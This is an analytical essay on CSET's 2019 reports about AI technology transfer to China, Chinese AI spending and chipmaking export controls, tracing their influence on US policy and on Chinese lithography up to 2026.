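Hannas and Chang's main judgement was that "the main practices enabling AI-related transfers are not illegal". The evidence supports this well if "practices" means routes. Hiring a professor, funding a start-up and attending a conference are all lawful in themselves, and the documents record many cases of each. Better policing would therefore not affect most of these routes.

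It is much weaker as a claim about the technology that was actually transferred. If outsiders can't tell whether an extralegal transaction is lawful, they can't tell whether most transactions are lawful. The method was also unlikely to detect theft, since thieves don't publicize it, and Hannas and Chang treated documented cases of espionage as outside the scope of an unclassified study. A single stolen program could also be worth more than a thousand conferences. CSET's press release added some confusion by stating that China used illegal means to support its programmes, when Hannas and Chang had written only that theft and espionage "may or may not be employed".

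Their broader claims about Chinese culture have weaker support. They attributed technology transfer more to a "particular mindset" than to a system, arguing that people in China attach less stigma to using other people's ideas. They also held that Chinese science favours practical work over theoretical breakthroughs, a view they took from older scholarship, including a book in which Hannas had argued that Asian writing systems curb creativity. In their view, this matters less than Americans suppose, because most science recombines known ideas, China invests on a huge scale, and applying a discovery may be worth more than making it. They thought America's belief that it could always out-innovate China was probably untenable.

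That warning was sensible, but it does not depend on a theory of the Chinese mind, because subsidies, free publicity and the cost of doing research from scratch would explain the same behaviour. Hannas and Chang themselves said that the Chinese diaspora and the internationalisation of science had made talk of what "China" can and cannot do mostly meaningless, and the same objection applies to talk of its mindset.

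### The five recommendations

The authors had little confidence that persuasion or penalties would make China give up these practices. They advised the US government to manage the problem instead:

1. Collect data. A task force under the Director of National Intelligence should monitor technology transactions on a much larger scale than the existing committee that reviews foreign investment.
2. Set standards for judging which transactions benefit the United States and the world, without drawing up lists of banned technologies.
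3. Explain American concerns to companies, universities, foreign governments and arriving students, including the penalties for some kinds of transfer.
4. Encourage foreign students and researchers, especially in AI, to stay and become citizens.
5. Expand America's own science base, with AI in the school curriculum and with scholarships and cheap loans.

Under the fourth heading, they proposed dedicated visas and an end to the country limits on green cards, as the talent reports did. Zwetsloot, Arnold and Heston, who wrote those reports, also contributed to this one.

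### Chinese students as an asset and as a route

This recommendation is slightly at odds with the rest of the study, which counts enrolment at US universities as a legal transfer route and student associations as an extralegal one. The high stay rate of Chinese AI PhDs limits how many could take a technology home to a start-up park. But some talent programmes offered a "two-bases" arrangement, under which recruits stay abroad and send information to China, and these recruits would still count as having stayed.

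Both reports can be right if scientists who settle in the United States contribute more there than they pass on to China, but neither report measured this. Hannas and Chang called the value of Chinese AI students "a mixed bag" and had no credible count of these students, only very rough estimates of 2,600 to 3,500 in graduate or postdoctoral work. Their support for immigration therefore rests on a plausible judgement that the contributions outweigh what is passed on.

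Toner had defended openness more directly at the June hearing on Chinese technology held by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She compared AI to electricity because AI is a general-purpose technology, and its military uses are a small part of the whole. AI researchers also publish most of their progress, even at Google and Microsoft. In her view, the typical US-China collaboration made a small improvement on a basic problem, and anyone could read the result.

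Broad restrictions would slow American laboratories, which depend on open exchange, and drive researchers abroad. Toner told the commission that keeping out top Chinese researchers was "a dream come true for the Chinese government".

Toner did accept narrow controls and borrowed a framework for them from Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America. Under it, a technology deserves more control if it is essential to military technology, if few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understand it, and if the United States is truly ahead. Toner thought the vast majority of AI research met none of these conditions.

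The commission's vice chairman, Robin Cleveland, raised the opposing concern at the same hearing. She said China was linking its civilian economy to its armed forces, and that American universities might become unwitting partners because the Chinese military could freely use the results of civilian research. Toner's argument that closing the border would do more harm than good doesn't remove that danger. It is convincing for research that anyone can read online, but less so for work that companies keep to themselves.

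### How much was China spending on its own AI?

CSET's *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) also used Chinese documents, in this case to estimate how much the Chinese government spent on domestic AI research and development (R&D) in 2018. Acharya and Arnold were responding to a widely repeated figure of $70 billion a year, which came from a speech by US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson. She had predicted that total spending on AI systems in China would reach at least that much by 2020. She had not said that the money would be public or go to research, but commentators compared the figure with the Pentagon's research budget.

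China publishes no AI research budget, so Acharya and Arnold started from the finance ministry's figures for all science spending and estimated what share went to AI. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for AI keywords and found 1,268 grants, which accounted for 3.1 per cent of the grant money. For applied research and development, they read the funding calls of a group of national programmes, which listed 594 projects. Of these, 22 counted as AI on a strict reading and 85 on a generous one.

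The military estimate was cruder. It rested on the assumptions that all science spending the ministry had not assigned to a purpose was military, that 60 per cent of this spending was R&D, and that AI's share was about the same as in civilian R&D.

| Type of R&D | Total in 2018 (billion RMB) | Assumed AI share | AI spending (billion US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.09–0.29 |
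| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 1.6–5.4 |
| Military | up to about 185 | 1–10% | 0.3–2.7 |
| All | up to about 622 | | 2.0–8.4 |

Acharya and Arnold assigned "very low certainty" to their total of $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. They were more confident that China was not spending tens of billions, and the table supports this. Public R&D in the table, including military R&D, totals about $90 billion across all subjects. Spending $70 billion on AI would have taken 78 per cent of that, and $20 billion would have taken 22 per cent, more than twice the highest share they assumed. The US government was planning about $1 billion of civilian and $4 billion of military AI research for 2020, so the two countries were probably spending on a similar scale.

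The estimate reveals little about military AI, because Acharya and Arnold assumed the military share of AI rather than observing it. MIT Technology Review reported that most of China's AI money seemed to go to non-military research and that the United States might be outspending China on defence. According to the South China Morning Post, a later CSET study of more than 18,300 public military contracts found that the Chinese military could be spending as much on AI as the American military, or more.

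### The China Initiative

The strongest objection to studies like Hannas and Chang's concerns their effect on the people they describe. In November 2018, ten months before their report, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it to charge academics with hiding Chinese affiliations. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, lost his job and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted him in 2021. Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, was under indictment for a year before prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said it had created a harmful perception of bias, though he had not found bias in the decisions to prosecute.

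CSET did not cause any of this, and Hannas and Chang recommended clear standards, advance warning and citizenship, which would have spared scientists some of the harm. But they wrote in their summary that the Chinese state, Chinese organisations and the diaspora had responded to AI "with agility and in lockstep". Their own evidence contradicts that, since they had found much of the transfer network disorganised and duplicative and noted that associations varied in how far they identified with China. An official who read only the summary might well have concluded that Chinese origin was a reason for suspicion. Investigations that frighten Chinese-born scientists also make it harder to persuade them to stay, a goal of both CSET projects.

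### Closing sources and copied models

Research of this kind depends on what Chinese organisations choose to publish, and the loss of the Thousand Talents lists was an early sign that access could shrink. In 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, cut many foreign institutions off from parts of its collection. But much material is still available. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, much the same kinds of sources that Hannas and Chang had used.

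That review was about distillation, a way of transferring AI capability that Hannas and Chang had not listed. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker model on the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had done this to their models without permission. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reported. That is about 670 per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary heavy users. In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

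On 8 September three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (advisory quoted in Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies granted that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but called these campaigns malicious because they extracted restricted, proprietary capabilities (gHale, *China-based AI Firms Distilling U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

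China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the accusations were unfounded. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Neither ministry's reply addressed whether the six companies had used fraudulent accounts.

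The dispute supports part of the 2019 report. Hannas and Chang had warned that a "diminished need for physical access" might make AI transfers harder to see, and distillation doesn't require a returning scholar, a consulate or a park. The dispute also shows the weakness of their legal categories. Distillation itself is not illegal, but doing it against a company's terms of use would be a breach of contract, which they had listed with espionage. Toner's argument for openness doesn't settle the matter either, because the American companies are trying to protect models they sell access to, not research they have published.

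Reuters described distillation as a way for Chinese developers to offset US limits on their access to advanced chips. If distillation works well enough, those limits will slow Chinese AI less than one would expect from chip counts alone.

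## AI chips, studied through the semiconductor supply chain

CSET's own proposal for limits, from December 2019, focused more on the machines that make chips than on the chips. Toner had argued that nobody could keep published AI research inside one country, but a machine that costs over $100 million and comes from a single company is much easier to track. The eight-page *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (Khan, 2019) explained how the United States, the Netherlands and Japan could use this to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. Saif Khan was a research fellow at the centre who had two physics degrees and had worked for a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, according to CSET's *Saif Khan*.

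### How a factory makes a chip

A chip is a piece of silicon that can hold billions of transistors, which are tiny switches. Engineers design the circuit with specialised software and send the design to a factory, or fab, that often belongs to another company. The fab builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a photolithography machine uses light to copy a pattern from a mask onto the coating. Other machines etch material away along the pattern, deposit new material and check the result. After dozens of these rounds, the wafer goes to another plant, which cuts it into chips, then packages and tests them.

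Each generation of this process is called a node and is named in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. The number once gave the size of a feature on the chip but is now mostly a label, though a smaller number still means smaller transistors, which run faster and use less energy. In 2019 China's most advanced chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), had reached 14 nm, while the world's leading fabs were preparing to mass-produce chips at 5 nm.

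A fab's lithography machines limit how fine a pattern it can print. In a single exposure, the narrowest lines in a dense pattern are about k × λ / NA wide, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens takes in, and k cannot fall below 0.25.

Argon fluoride (ArF) immersion tools use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A layer of water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35, so the smallest features they can print in a single exposure are about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) tools use 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which lowers the limit to about 10 nm. Fabs can get below the immersion limit by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning, but this is slower and spoils more chips.

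ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026. In 2019, ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only companies selling immersion lithography tools.

### Khan's argument

The brief has five steps:

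1. Advanced AI needs specialised chips. Training a system such as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could cost tens of millions of dollars even on AI chips, and orders of magnitude more on less specialised ones.
2. These chips need leading-edge fabs, typically at 16 nm or smaller.
3. Such fabs need lithography tools that only Dutch and Japanese companies sell.
4. China is very unlikely to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. It lacks people with the know-how, the technology is extremely complex, established firms have the advantage, and central planning wastes money.
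5. If the three governments withheld EUV and immersion tools, Chinese fabs would therefore eventually be able to make nothing finer than 90 nm chips.

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a later CSET report by Khan and a colleague, gives details on the first two steps. CSET estimated that AI chips were tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors. A thousandfold gain equals 26 years of ordinary improvement in those processors. Using older AI chips raised costs at least tenfold. Because these arguments are about cost, a government that cared enough could still pay more or link many weaker chips together.

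The last step would take time, because Chinese fabs already owned foreign machines that would keep working as long as somebody could repair them. Khan gave no date by which they would stop. He chose 90 nm because the Chinese company Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was developing tools for that node, though he saw little evidence that the tools were reliable or commercially viable.

### Where to set the threshold

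Khan suggested that controls begin at either 45 or 65 nm. A ban that also covered 90 nm would push Chinese fabs towards SMEE's machines, with little security benefit because 90 nm AI chips are so slow. The brief understates how much the choice between the two thresholds matters. With a 45 nm threshold, China could still buy the tools for 65 nm chips, so limiting it to 90 nm would require the 65 nm threshold.

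The US control list and the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some forty states, already covered lithography equipment for 45 nm and below. Sellers had to apply for a licence, but governments often granted one. Khan's main proposal, which needed no new list of goods, was "presumptive denial", under which officials refuse a licence unless the seller shows why they should make an exception. The United States already treated applications to supply Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in this way.

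### The equipment makers

The brief's table of leading equipment companies shows who would have to cooperate and who might lose money.

| Company | Country | Share of world equipment market (%) | Share of its revenue from China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | 18.8 | 30 |
| Lam Research | United States | 16.8 | 16 |
| KLA-Tencor | United States | 6.4 | 16 |
| ASML | Netherlands | 17.6 | 15 |
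| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 16.7 | 18 |
| Nikon | Japan | about 2 | 28 |

The six firms held 78 per cent of the market, and the three American firms among them held 42 per cent. ASML and Nikon, the two that made immersion lithography tools, together held less than 20 per cent. The United States had the largest share of the industry, but no American company made immersion tools, the tightest choke-point, so it needed Dutch cooperation above all. If the Dutch refused, Khan proposed that the United States and Japan restrict etching, deposition and process-control equipment, which he called secondary choke-points.

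American firms would lose sales either way, since a fab that cannot buy lithography machines has no use for the equipment that goes with them. The revenue column is only a rough measure of this risk because it covers each company's whole business, including cameras in Nikon's 28 per cent.

The evidence behind the brief was thin. Khan took the market shares from an article on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors, and cited two more articles by the same analyst. He based his claim that know-how was China's main bottleneck on CSET's own analysis and unnamed experts. He called his analysis of China's prospects "preliminary", and said in a note that it was unclear how long China would take to acquire the know-how if it made a concerted effort. Yet he wrote in his summary that China "very likely will fail". He was more careful about the policy, listing lost revenue, the relocation of companies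 to countries without controls, and Chinese retaliation as possible drawbacks. He left a full assessment to a later report.

### What influence did the brief have?

One part of Khan's plan was already under way when he published it in December 2019, so his brief is very unlikely to have caused it. The United States had pressed the Netherlands that year to block the sale of an EUV machine to China, and no EUV machine has gone there since. CNAS (2025) credits the first Trump administration with this policy.

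CSET has a stronger claim to have influenced the export controls of 7 October 2022. These required licences to export advanced chips, software and a wide range of chipmaking equipment to China, as CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* describes. The controls also restricted the help that American citizens and green card holders could give to Chinese chipmaking.

In a Carnegie Endowment history of President Biden's China policy, Chivvis (2026) writes that many of Biden's technology advisers had developed their thinking at institutes such as CSET. Matheny went to the White House, and Tarun Chhabra, another CSET alumnus, ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council (NSC). Chhabra and Chris McGuire led the effort to identify choke points in the chip supply chain. The directorate had settled on its approach by the summer of 2021.

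Khan joined the same directorate in April 2021. He focused on semiconductors, AI and quantum technology, according to *Saif Khan*, a profile by IFP, the think tank where he now works. He also served as counsellor to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department writes and enforces export controls.

This is good evidence that people from CSET, and the choke-point argument they had worked on, helped shape the policy, but it doesn't show that officials acted because of the 2019 brief. By then Khan had published longer reports, the National Security Commission on AI had reached similar conclusions with Matheny as a member, and the Pentagon had separate concerns about the Chinese military. NSC officials also believed computing power and AI ability were so closely linked that a small early restriction would have large effects later.

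The policy also went further than Khan's published advice. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), the fuller assessment he had promised, recommended presumptive denial for EUV and immersion tools and for some materials and software. But Khan wanted most chip sales to China for civilian use to continue, with exceptions for military systems and human rights abuses. A companion report, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), described the choke-points in detail.

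The Biden administration restricted chips as well as tools, starting with Nvidia's A100 and H100. According to Chivvis, it also stopped aiming for a sufficient lead over China and sought the largest lead possible. CSET's funder had worried about this pursuit of superiority. In 2025 the second Trump administration reversed a ban on two less powerful chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes a former official who said export controls "aren't in vogue".

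### Chinese chips after the controls

When the American rules came out, CNAS's *New US Export Controls Need Allied Support* (2022) urged Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar ones. Both tightened their controls in 2023, but the Dutch measures fell well short of Khan's proposal. Chinese firms can still buy the NXT:1980Di, an ASML immersion machine that can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that restrictions on some advanced DUV equipment applied only to particular Chinese companies. ASML sold 70 per cent of its immersion systems to China in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2022, according to the news site Space War's coverage of the investigation.

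The equipment makers at first earned more from China. Five of the six companies in Khan's table, all but Nikon, made 39 per cent of their revenue there in 2024, according to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*. ASML's share rose from the 15 per cent in the brief to 36 per cent that year, then fell to about 16 per cent by the first half of 2026. Customers who expected tighter rules probably caused some of the rise by stockpiling.

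SMIC moved from 14 nm to 7 nm. This was consistent with Khan's figures, in which immersion tools served nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts* attributes the 7 nm chips to machines that China bought from ASML before the restrictions. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says that SMIC and Huawei are still acquiring immersion tools. Both accounts can be true, because a fab could develop the process on old machines and expand production with newer ones.

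SMIC has also tried to reach 5 nm, but too few of the chips work. TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. The ban on EUV has therefore had roughly the effect Khan expected. His prediction of a 90 nm ceiling remains untested because governments never banned the sale of immersion tools to China as a whole.

### Chinese lithography machines

Khan's prediction about China's own machines runs to the end of 2029. In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna, which was founded in 2023 and had absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027.

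An unnamed source told Reuters that the machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines a year with ASML's 130. Even twenty a year would be about 15 per cent of ASML's figure.

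A month before this news, the AI Futures Project had forecast when such machines would make advanced chips on a commercial scale. It judged that China's best immersion prototype of 2025 matched ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, it took ASML eight years to sell a machine capable of 7 nm and TSMC eleven years to use immersion tools for commercial 7 nm production. Adding these gaps to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. A second method, which compared the two industries' development from their beginnings, gave 2032 to 2038. For EUV, the two methods together gave 2037 to 2044.

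ASML's history is a weak basis for a forecast because it is the history of only one company, and China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover. Khan was also among those who commented on the forecast, so it is not wholly independent of the 2019 brief. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects fully Chinese DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. Still, a handful of immersion machines is not yet the competitive industry that Khan thought China would fail to build.

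China's EUV effort supports his view that know-how was the bottleneck, but it also shows a way around it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project had built a prototype with parts from old ASML machines. The prototype could produce EUV light but not working chips. People involved said building it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Recruiting them is the kind of transfer Hannas and Chang had described.

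### Do controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Treasury officials raised this objection inside the Biden administration before the 2022 rules. According to Chivvis, they thought China would catch up anyway, that cutting off chips would push Beijing to build its own industry, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. NSC officials replied that President Xi was already trying to replace foreign technology, so continued sales would mainly help the Chinese military and state hackers develop AI sooner.

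The NSC was right about China's intentions. SMEE was founded in 2002, and a 2015 Chinese government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries*. China missed that target by more than a year.

But a toolmaker also needs customers, because its machines improve only when fabs run real wafers through them. Chinese fabs had avoided domestic lithography machines while they could buy from ASML. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate such a machine". By 2025 SMIC was testing a lithography machine from Yuliangsheng. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have also sold far more since the controls began, which weakens Khan's secondary choke-points.

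Huawei is the clearest case for the Treasury's side. It lost access to TSMC's fabs in September 2020 and turned to supporting Chinese toolmakers. SiCarrier, an equipment firm spun out of Huawei, was founded the following year, and its affiliate Yuliangsheng supplied part of the team now building immersion machines at Aishengna. Huawei's shift began with a restriction on chips, most of which Khan's 2021 plan would have left on sale.

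How much this matters depends on how long China takes to catch up. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued that the chip controls had "barely slowed China down" and had hurt the United States. AEI disagrees, arguing that Huawei's small output leaves Chinese AI companies short of computing power. The production figures support AEI's view for now, but they don't measure how far improved software has made up for the shortage. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Ball (2025) blamed the gaps on the failure to align American controls with those of allies, and cited immersion tools as perhaps the best example.

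AEI wants a presumption of denial for all of China and limits on servicing the machines already there. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in the summer of 2026, would ban sales and servicing of immersion tools. If it passed and the Dutch and Japanese enforced it, Chinese fabs would have to maintain their ASML machines without ASML's help, which would be the first real test of Khan's 90 nm prediction.
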